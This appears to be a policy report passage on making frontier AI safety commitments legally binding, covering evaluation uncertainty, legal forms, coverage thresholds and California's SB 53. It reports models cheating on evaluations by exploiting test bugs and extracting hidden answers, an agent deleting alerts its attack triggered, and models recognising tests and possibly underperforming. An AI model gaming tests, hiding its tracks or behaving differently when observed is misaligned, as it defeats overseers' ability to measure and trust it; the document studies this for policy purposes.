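METR met such a problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set of tools. It exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods, in one case extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore published three readings of the same data:

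| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

If a statute set its threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, the model would fall below it on the first reading and above it on the other two. METR considered none of the numbers robust. It relied mainly on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

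How to count cheating depends on the purpose of the test. Treating it as failure makes sense if the test is meant to show whether a model can do honest engineering work. In a hacking test, finding a way in that the designers overlooked is arguably the skill being tested. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.3-Codex found a password in a logging service instead of exploiting the intended encryption flaw. OpenAI called such behaviour realistic, fixed the test and ran it again, and the model then found the intended flaw. In another scenario, the model deleted the alerts its attack had triggered, using a key the designers had accidentally left exposed. After OpenAI fixed the test, the model failed, and OpenAI recorded a fail.

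Proxy tasks can also miss what happens when people use a model. A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out, and the largest public one in a biology laboratory found that models helped much less than benchmarks had suggested. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The novices had eight weeks to work through laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

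The trial could not settle whether the models helped, because so few people in either group finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a doubling, so the trial could not establish whether a model met a legal threshold set at doubling a novice's chance of success. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis.

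Trials of this size also take too long to inform a decision on whether to release a model. This one ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, newer models had overtaken the ones it tested. Smaller trials are faster but less informative. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. That trial measured the quality of a written plan, whereas Hong and colleagues measured laboratory work.

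Poor elicitation biases tests towards a false finding of safety. On AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. For its separate set of short hacking tasks, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it says this understates what they can do. Removing a model's safeguards can also introduce errors. Anthropic suspected that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had somewhat worse scientific judgment than the finished one. Because the model's poor judgment was a main reason for the CB-2 decision, Anthropic modestly lowered its confidence in that decision.

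Models may also behave differently because they are in a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell the difference without saying so. If a model underperforms whenever it recognises a test, repeating the test will not correct the error.

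Finally, tests become less informative as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even under the token cap. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate a time horizon. Anthropic has stopped running several automated tests of AI research ability because recent models beat the best human scores. A high score on such a test still shows that a model has the ability, but the test can no longer distinguish a model that has just reached the danger level from one far beyond it. A statute that named a particular test and pass mark could be out of date within a year.

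### Acting before the proof is complete

Developers already make decisions with evidence like this, and a legislature could require some of the same methods. One method is to set the threshold for tightening safeguards well below the level of real danger. For example, a company worried about models that can carry out a whole attack on a hardened target might tighten its safeguards once a model can complete an attack on an undefended one.

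The size of that margin should depend on how fast models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. At that rate, a company that acts when its models reach half the dangerous level has less than five months before they reach that level. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

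Under precautionary classification, a company treats a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when its tests could not rule out that the model would significantly help with weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year for the same reason. In July 2026 Anthropic again treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

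For example, in February 2026 OpenAI applied its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without definite proof that the model had reached the High level, because it could no longer exclude the possibility. OpenAI had three cyber tests, each with a "canary" threshold meant to give early warning. Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, but GPT-5.3-Codex met all three, in part by completing 12 of 15 simulated network attacks. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate set of tests by Irregular, an outside security company.

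This resolves much of the statistical problem. A law could require safeguards whenever a company fails to rule out a capability, so uncertain results would lead to caution. It would also remove some of the incentive to test badly, because a weak test would rule out very little. However, some harmless models would carry unnecessary restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges that its cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 block some legitimate work.

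Companies currently decide for themselves when to be cautious. In a test of online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but OpenAI's cyber tests also had acknowledged flaws, and OpenAI took its result as a reason for stronger safeguards. A statute would have to specify whether an inconclusive result counts as reaching the threshold.

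Precaution also works badly for the most serious duty, which is to abandon a model under undertaking IV. A company that must add safeguards when in doubt can still release its model, but a requirement to stop when in doubt could halt nearly every frontier model, since testers can seldom exclude a rare ability. The duty to abandon a model therefore needs a different trigger, such as positive evidence of the capability together with evidence that the safeguards fail.

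Repeated testing is needed because test results go out of date. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training. When AISI tested Mythos Preview again, its results jumped without a new product launch, so tests required only before a launch would not have detected the change. Companies should re-test after any substantial change to the model, the tools around it or the amount of computing it may use. A company would also have to report every round, since it could otherwise repeat a test until it got the result it wanted.

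A safety case uses this evidence to support each step of a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required operators of offshore oil and gas installations to prepare such cases since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case for Fable 5.1 might start from the claim that the risk of a biological catastrophe would stay low after public release. Two claims would support this. The first is that the model cannot replace the experts needed to make a new weapon, based on the panels' ratings. The second is that people cannot use the model to make a known weapon, because filters block dangerous exchanges, only vetted users get exemptions, and security measures protect the weights from theft. Anthropic's regular risk reports already connect capabilities, threats and safeguards in roughly this way.

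The argument is useful to a regulator, who can see its weak points and ask what would follow if the expert panel were wrong, or whether the filters would be enough by themselves. The balance between the two claims will change as models improve. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex for its ability to sabotage AI research, and OpenAI's card includes Apollo's warning that the model's growing skill may weaken safety arguments based mainly on inability. Companies will then have to rely more on their safeguards, which testers can measure more directly by trying to break them.

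A safety case can be biased because the company that writes it wants a particular conclusion. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed all 14 people on board, found that the assumption that the aircraft was safe had undermined its safety case from the start. A safety case also does not remove the need to say how much risk is tolerable. But unlike a single test score, it sets out the company's reasoning so that others can challenge it.

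### What a rule can fairly demand of a test

Tests of this quality can support a law about how companies test and what they must do when results are doubtful, but not a law that requires certainty or fixes a single pass mark for years.

A company can document its method before it sees the score. The record should identify the threat scenario, the version of the model, the tools and token budget, the number of attempts and the threshold. It should also say how the company will count refusals and cheating, because that choice alone changed METR's estimate from 11.3 hours to over 270. OpenAI counts refusals on biological tests as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that it does not mistake a refusal for a lack of capability. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance, and registered their analysis plan before they learned who had used the models.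 They lowered the bar for one task after the trial, but before they knew which group would benefit, and they reported the change. A rule could let companies amend their methods on the same terms.

Companies should report the uncertainty in every result. A company whose model fails ten out of ten attempts should add that the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It should also describe sources of doubt that a confidence interval doesn't capture, such as the absence of defenders in AISI's networks or signs that the model recognised the test. A company that knowingly left out this information could then be liable for a misleading report, even if nobody could prove what the model was capable of.

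Another qualified team should be able to repeat the test and get a similar result. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers the differences unimportant, and for CB-1 they are, since both models score far above the experts. But if the legal threshold had been 0.57, the update would have changed which model exceeded it. Companies cannot publish everything needed to repeat the test, because models may learn published questions in training and some test material would help an attacker. They can instead keep the questions, settings and complete logs for an inspector.

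That requires outside access, whoever the inspector is. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without its usual guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning and instructions for running it with OpenAI's own tools. Such access lets an outsider check for poor elicitation and see how a model reached its score. But it did not let METR check whether a model had merely become better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, which METR says would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

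## What legal forms can a safety promise take?

A legislature that wants companies to keep the Seoul commitments can choose how much discretion to leave them. The most lenient option is to require a company to publish a safety framework but let it decide what the framework contains. Under the strictest, a regulator or a court decides whether the company should have released a model. The table shows how undertaking IV, the promise to hold back a model whose risk cannot be reduced enough, might read in five legal forms. The wordings are illustrative and are not taken from any statute.

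| Form | How undertaking IV would read | What counts as a breach | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Disclosure duty | Publish a framework stating when, if ever, you would hold back a model | Publishing nothing, or leaving that statement out | The regulator, by pointing to the gap |
| (b) Duty to follow the framework | Hold back any model that your framework requires you to hold back | Developing or releasing such a model | The regulator, from the framework and the company's records |
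| (c) Minimum content | Set a measurable threshold for each listed risk, and hold back any model above it that you cannot make safe | A framework without such a threshold, or a release that ignores it | The regulator, unless the law makes the company justify its threshold |
| (d) Government threshold and licence | Do not train or release a model above the official threshold without a licence | Going ahead without a licence | The company, which must show in advance that the risk is low enough |
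| (e) Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, if necessary by holding a model back | Releasing a model that a careful developer would have held back | The injured person, usually after the harm |

An imaginary case shows how much the choice of legal form matters. A developer has promised in its framework not to release a model that can "reliably" take over a company's network, unless safeguards prevent that use. In testing, the model takes over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, as Mythos Preview did at AISI. The developer's filters stop only some attacks, but it releases the model anyway, reasoning that a model that succeeds three times in ten does not do so reliably.

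### A duty to publish

Under a disclosure duty, this developer has broken no law, because it published a framework. Its critics can only object to the word "reliably". A company could even comply by writing that it would never hold back a model. But publishing nothing would be a breach, which a regulator could prove quickly. Six of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had no framework for severe risks, so a disclosure duty that covered them would have addressed the clearest failure so far.

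Supporters value disclosure mainly for the evidence it produces. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench policies that do not work if they regulate AI early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure lets governments learn before they commit to detailed rules. It is also fairly cheap, because companies already produce much of this information for their own use, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out.

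American lawmakers also have a constitutional reason to start here. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. A duty to publish test results fits that description better than a duty to declare how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, which is partly a value judgment.

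California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested that report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill. Its guiding idea, "trust but verify", became the basis of SB 53, which he signed a year later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the law as filling a void left by Congress. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Outsiders then check the companies' claims with help from independent evaluators, legally protected whistleblowers, and incident reports.

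Critics reply that a company can produce all the documents and be no safer. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, quotes an analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who said the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". Some scholars who want stronger regulation similarly criticize what they call "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of reform. Bommasani and colleagues answer that public information lets governments, journalists and researchers hold companies to account, as long as there are clear standards and a plan for using what companies disclose.

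The record since Seoul supports only part of this answer. Stelling and colleagues could identify the weak points of twelve frameworks because the companies had made the frameworks public. Outsiders also saw xAI drop its thresholds for cyberattacks after its own model had exceeded them. But none of these outsiders had the power to object, and a disclosure duty alone would not have given them that power.

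### A duty to follow the framework

A duty to follow the framework gives a regulator that power, within the limits of what the company wrote. In the hypothetical case, the regulator would have to prove that three successes in ten attempts counts as "reliably". If the law lets the developer define the word, the regulator will lose. The regulator would have a much stronger case if internal records showed that the developer's own staff had judged the model to be over the threshold. The duty is therefore much easier to enforce against a company that ignores its own findings than against one that interprets them in its own favour.

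A law that holds a company to its own safety standard is attractive because legislators do not need to know how to test a model. The company also cannot easily call the standard impossible, since it wrote it. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly for this reason. Albergotti reports that the company argued the bill would formalise what it and other developers were already doing.

OpenAI warned that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 looked like a simple requirement to keep new construction from harming the environment, but it has led to long lawsuits that delay building to this day. The comparison is a fair warning about letting private groups sue, since many have used CEQA to delay projects they opposed for other reasons. A frontier AI law that only a public authority can enforce carries much less of that risk.

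### Would companies write vaguer frameworks?

A more serious objection is that companies will promise less once their promises bind them. The argument has four premises:

1. The company writes its own framework and can change it.
2. A specific promise is easier to break, and to prove broken, than a vague one.
3. Breaking a promise costs more once the law enforces it.
4. Writing a vague promise costs the company little.

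A simple model shows how they fit together. Let V be what a specific promise is worth to the company in customers, recruits and goodwill, compared with a vague one. Let r be the chance that a model will one day trigger the promise. The company can then hold the model back, at a cost C, or release it and risk a loss F (the penalty plus any other damage) with a probability q of getting caught. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so the specific promise is worth making only if

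V > r × min(C, qF)

Suppose the promise has a 10 percent chance of being triggered, holding the model back would cost the company $100 million, and a breach has a 50 percent chance of being discovered. If a discovered breach costs the company $1 million, the expected cost of a specific promise is only $50,000, so the company has little reason to avoid specific wording but would break the promise if it were triggered. If a discovered breach costs $1 billion, the company will comply, and the expected cost rises to $10 million. The company will then prefer vague wording unless specific wording is worth that much to it. A penalty large enough to change the release decision therefore also gives the company a reason to weaken the promise. In this example, that incentive stops growing once a discovered breach costs $200 million, because beyond that point complying is cheaper than breaching.

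The second premise doesn't always hold, because a vague promise protects a company only if the company's own interpretation counts. If a regulator or court can decide what "reliably" means, a precise number may be safer for the company because it knows what it has to meet. The fourth premise also depends on the law, since vagueness hurts the company if a regulator can reject a vague framework.

The evidence is mixed on the prediction that companies will weaken their safety promises if the law enforces them. Most frameworks were vague before any law enforced them, and xAI removed its thresholds in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic gave up its unilateral pledge to pause in February 2026, after the signing, which fits the prediction. But its new policy tied a pause to what rivals do, so competition may explain the change just as well. Meanwhile, Meta described the threats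 its framework covers in more detail, and Google DeepMind added new risks to its own.

These changes suggest a narrower version of the objection. Companies have little to fear from describing risks in detail, but they have good reason to weaken promises that could force them to give up a product. Undertaking IV is the most expensive promise in the Seoul text, so companies are most likely to weaken it if the law only requires them to follow their frameworks. A statute could slow this by keeping the old wording in force for any model already in training when the company changes its framework, but preventing it requires some control over what the framework contains.

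### Minimum content

The mildest kind of control is a list of topics that a company's safety framework must cover. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), SB 53 requires a framework to cover, among other things, how the developer reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. This settles whether such internal use counts, which the Seoul text left open by not defining "deploy". But a company can still cover every topic in vague terms such as "as appropriate".

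A stronger law would require measurable thresholds. If the developer in the imaginary case had to set a maximum success rate, and chose 20 percent, it could no longer defend the release by arguing over what "reliably" means. But ten attempts are too few for the regulator to prove that the model's success rate was above 20 percent, or for the developer to prove that it was below. If the statute put the burden of proof on the developer, the release would therefore be a breach.

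A law can set precise rules or broad principles. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a speed limit, which is a rule, with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a principle. Drivers know in advance what a speed limit permits, and the police can enforce it mechanically. The principle adapts to fog and ice, but drivers and police may disagree about what it requires. The paper recommends starting with principles for frontier AI and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

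Schuett and colleagues argue that the law should require developers to have the kind of framework the companies promised in Seoul. It should describe the framework's purpose and main parts, including the commitment to pause, without fixing the thresholds. They give four reasons: the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, work on thresholds is new, there are no settled methods for testing dangerous capabilities, and experts disagree about which safeguards are enough. They also doubt that legislators, regulators or standards bodies know enough to fill in the details, because the companies hold most of the expertise and relevant data. They therefore recommend that regulators begin by closely reviewing what companies write and correcting it where necessary. They suggest that some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices.

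This advice responds to the danger that early rules will lock in poor methods, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls ossification. AISI's longest hacking tasks, for example, would make a poor official test, because Mythos Preview already solves all of them. Specific rules can also encourage companies to comply mechanically and exploit loopholes in the wording. But Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a company whose interests differ from the public's may interpret principles in its own favour. They say it is unclear whether rules or principles suit such companies better.

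One option is to put the details in a document that is easier to change than a statute. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies draw up lists of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. To take over a network, for example, a model must be able to find a flaw, write code that exploits it and move from one machine to the next. Each skill is easier to test for than the whole attack, and a model that has all but one of them is close to being able to carry it out. Frameworks and laws could then refer to the list instead of each company's own wording. This would settle arguments over phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's original framework, which Pistillo cites as one that reasonable readers interpret differently. However, standards bodies that need broad agreement can be slow, and industry may dominate them.

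Schuett and colleagues made their recommendation conditional on several assumptions about the state of the field, some of which have weakened since 2024. AISI now runs demanding tests itself, so at least one government has serious expertise, and most frameworks share a structure. But tests still go out of date within months, and experts still disagree about how much risk is tolerable. It therefore makes sense to write procedural rules now, such as requiring companies to name the person who decides on a release, record test methods in advance and test again after major changes. The threshold can remain a principle that the company applies and the regulator reviews. A year after SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues still list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make.

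Minimum content requirements also help companies that want to be careful. Imagine two rivals whose models each need three more months of safety work. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so each has a reason to release early whatever the other does, even if both would prefer to wait together. A rule that makes both wait removes the advantage of going first. Anthropic made a version of this argument for SB 53, warning that without the law companies may put growth ahead of safety and transparency.

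The argument is sound, but a duty to publish or follow one's own framework provides little of this protection. Under such a duty, each company is bound only by its own promises, so a careful company still loses customers to a rival that promised less. Only a shared minimum safety standard would put companies on equal terms. It would also remove much of the justification for the clauses in which Anthropic and OpenAI make their own restraint depend on competitors, but some would remain because the law would not reach every rival.

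### Government thresholds and licences

If the law sets only minimum content, the company still decides whether to release its model. A licence gives that decision to the government. The developer in the imaginary case would have to apply before release and show either that its model was below the official threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. With three successes in ten and leaky filters, it could show neither. If it released the model anyway, the regulator would only need to prove that the developer had no licence.

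Anderljung and colleagues proposed a standard in a 2023 paper that closely resembles undertaking IV. Under it, a developer that cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence should not deploy the model, should protect it from theft and should consider deleting it. Further experiments might need a regulator's approval. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the paper, though contributors did not necessarily agree with every claim.

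Anderljung and colleagues compare two ways to enforce such standards. A supervisory authority can punish companies after a violation by naming them publicly, fining them or, in extreme cases, barring them from the market. Licensing requires companies to get permission beforehand, as is already the case for medicines, airlines and power stations. Prevention is better than punishment when a single failure could cause irreversible, large-scale harm. Even so, the paper recommends licences only for the most dangerous AI activities, where evidence points to large-scale harm and other methods seem inadequate.

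Undertaking IV covers development as well as deployment, so a licence for release would enforce only half of it. Before a model is released, thieves can steal it and the company's own staff may already be using it widely. Anderljung and colleagues therefore consider licences for development too. The United States already requires special certification to test experimental aircraft, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests phasing in development licences. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually need approval to begin. A regulator would also use independent tests to decide whether a model could be released. Companies that refused to take part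 could lose access to advanced chips.

Anderljung and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which doubt about a model's safety would not by itself block its release. If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure, the company may release the model under close monitoring, perhaps for twelve months, with limits on who may receive the weights. If they find severe risks only in some uses, the company must block those uses. Only a severe risk that safeguards cannot adequately reduce leads to a refusal.

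Opponents of licensing also fear capture by large firms. Compliance costs may keep small competitors out, and a regulator that depends on companies for knowledge may adopt their views. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They suggest subsidies for smaller developers, independent expertise, participation by a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and waiting periods before officials can take jobs in the industry.

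Belfield responds to the first danger by arguing that frontier training is already too expensive for small companies, so a rule limited to the largest training runs would burden only a few very large ones. This argument depends on training costs staying high. Pistillo cites DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly beat leading American models on several tests. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, said it had trained the model for under $5.6 million. If developers keep finding cheaper methods, a licence that once affected only very large companies could become a barrier for newcomers.

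Regulators will find the second danger harder to avoid. OpenAI underestimated its own model before the Hugging Face break-in, and a regulator that had relied on OpenAI's tests would have made the same mistake. Licensing therefore needs a public body that can test models itself, because otherwise a licence could make a company's own judgment look like the government's.

### A duty of care

A duty of care covers the most conduct, because a company could follow every specific rule and still be liable for carelessness. But it is usually the last of these legal forms to take effect. In the imaginary case, nobody could claim damages on the day of the release. If a criminal later used the model to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital would have to prove that the developer had been careless, that the attack would have failed without the model, and how much it had lost.

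The developer's wording would give it little protection, because the court would apply its own standard of care. The record of three captured networks would be evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Legislators would not have to predict which risks matter or which tests will work, since courts can raise the standard as knowledge improves. Liability also makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. Schuett and colleagues identify these costs to others as one reason not to rely on self-regulation.

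American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size L of the loss:

B < P × L

Suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $200 million and remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a careful developer would wait. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $100 million and the developer could release the model. No test described so far can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so a court would have to judge the decision without knowing the probability on which the formula depends.

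Liability has another weakness when losses are this large, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion that faces the 1 in 1,000 chance has an expected loss of only $50 million. The delay would cost it four times as much, so fear of damages alone would not make it wait. Schuett and colleagues note that the costs of frontier AI could exceed what developers can pay, and they list compulsory insurance among the measures that could work in advance. An insurer would have a reason to demand better safeguards, but it would have to price a risk that nobody can measure well. A legislature could instead let a public authority sue before any harm occurs, which would make the duty of care work more like a licence with the burden of proof reversed.

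Liability can also restore developers' incentive to write vague frameworks. An injured person may cite a strict framework to show that the developer knew what care required, so company lawyers may advise promising less. Legislators can counter this by making compliance with a regulator-reviewed framework count as evidence of reasonable care.

### Whom should the law cover?

All five forms need a test for which companies or models they apply to. Schuett and colleagues describe three difficulties in writing one: covering dangerous models without burdening harmless ones, letting developers know whether they are covered before the duties begin, and keeping the test workable as technology changes. Each of the main candidate tests handles some of these difficulties well and others badly.

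| Criterion | When a developer knows that it is covered | What the criterion misses | What it covers needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Small or efficient models with dangerous abilities | Large models without them |
| Revenue | When it closes its accounts | A small company with a powerful model | A large company with ordinary models |
| Capability | After testing | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal | Little, if the tests are good |
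| The company as a whole | Before training | New developers that do not yet qualify | Low-risk projects in a covered company |

Capability is the measure closest to what legislators care about, but a promise not to develop a model has to apply before anyone can test the finished model. Belfield argues that this is why governments have turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A company can estimate it in advance, and only a few companies carry out the largest training runs. The European Union uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, while a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

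Training compute is a crude measure of risk. Schuett and colleagues call compute a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Developers also find ways to get more capability from less compute. Anderljung and colleagues describe how Stanford researchers spent less than $600 in 2023 using another OpenAI model's answers to adapt a Meta model to imitate ChatGPT, although later research found that such copies fall short of the original. Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model, which affects what the model can do.

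A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Belfield thought in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 2,000 times the American threshold of 10²⁶, might be possible by 2030. If that happened, models far behind the frontier would still exceed the threshold, and a law meant for a handful of developers could apply to many more.

A revenue threshold can protect small companies from heavy costs. It works best as an additional condition for expensive duties such as annual audits, because a start-up with few customers may still train a dangerous model. Covering the whole company suits duties that are not tied to one model, such as assigning responsibility for safety or controlling internal deployment. It also prevents a developer from avoiding the law by splitting its work into several smaller models. The law would still need a way to decide which companies to cover, such as their total spending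 on AI research.

These criteria can work in sequence. Schuett and colleagues use compute as a first filter. Developers above the threshold must assess their models thoroughly, and the results determine whether stricter duties follow. Under undertaking IV, a large training run would trigger the duty to test, and dangerous results would trigger the duty to hold back. Bommasani and colleagues add that policymakers should be able to replace the compute measure as well as adjust the threshold. If only the legislature can replace it, developers may have moved on to other methods before it acts.

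## What have California, New York and Illinois made binding?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each law lists topics that the framework must cover, but none limits how dangerous a model may be. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which share most of their wording with SB 53, take effect on 1 January 2027.

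California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which comes close to undertaking IV. The law firm ZwillGen lists other SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 left out: safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, the ability to shut a model down completely, and penalties based on the cost of computing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described a "very light-touch approach" and recorded how lawmakers had narrowed it further to meet objections, for example by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030.

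### Who is covered

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run it intends to take past that threshold, so some duties apply before the model is finished. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full text.

The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Lawmakers raised this threshold from $100 million. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't need a framework. Civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trains a dangerous model with investors'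 money could fail to report an incident without facing a civil penalty under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

Six original Seoul signatories failed to publish a framework for severe risks, and these limits also affect how many of them SB 53 can require to publish one. Two of the six, IBM and Samsung, easily exceed the revenue limit, but the law applies to them only if they also train a model above the compute limit.

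An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust who was covered. Under the final law, California's Department of Technology makes recommendations each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides. That makes it harder to replace the compute test quickly, though Bommasani and colleagues had advised policymakers to make sure they could.

### What the framework has to contain

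A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Seoul text left "severe" undefined, but SB 53 has figures. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

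- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The wording on cyberattacks leaves out a threat that some companies already plan for. If criminals direct a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack may fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however much damage it does, because humans are supervising the model. OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover both criminals who use a model and models that act alone. But SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't require it to follow the parts of its framework about attacks that humans direct.

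SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten matters. Several come from the Seoul commitments, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, outside assessment and internal governance. The law is more specific than the commitments about what happens inside the company. The developer must describe its review before extensive internal use of a model and how it manages the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

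The company still decides how to address each topic. According to the Assembly committee, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A developer could define its threshold as "a significant increase in risk", or write that it uses no outside assessors, and argue that it had covered the topic.

SB 53 also lets the developer change its framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that a new model exceeds one of its thresholds. It could raise the threshold on 2 March, release the model on 3 March and publish the new framework on 1 April. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of the release, which would make the change harder to hide. But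 SB 53 does not hold a model already in training or testing to the old framework, and it is unclear whether a change takes effect before the developer publishes it.

### What developers must disclose

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report mainly gives basic product information, such as contact details, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in a model card. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025. If it now released a model above the compute threshold without any such document, it would be breaking the law.

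SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party, so a model used only by the company's staff needs no report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. The developer has to send a summary only if it has carried out an assessment, which it does as its own framework prescribes.

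SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. The exemption protects a company that made an honest mistake in testing, but probably not one that claimed to have followed its framework when its records showed otherwise.

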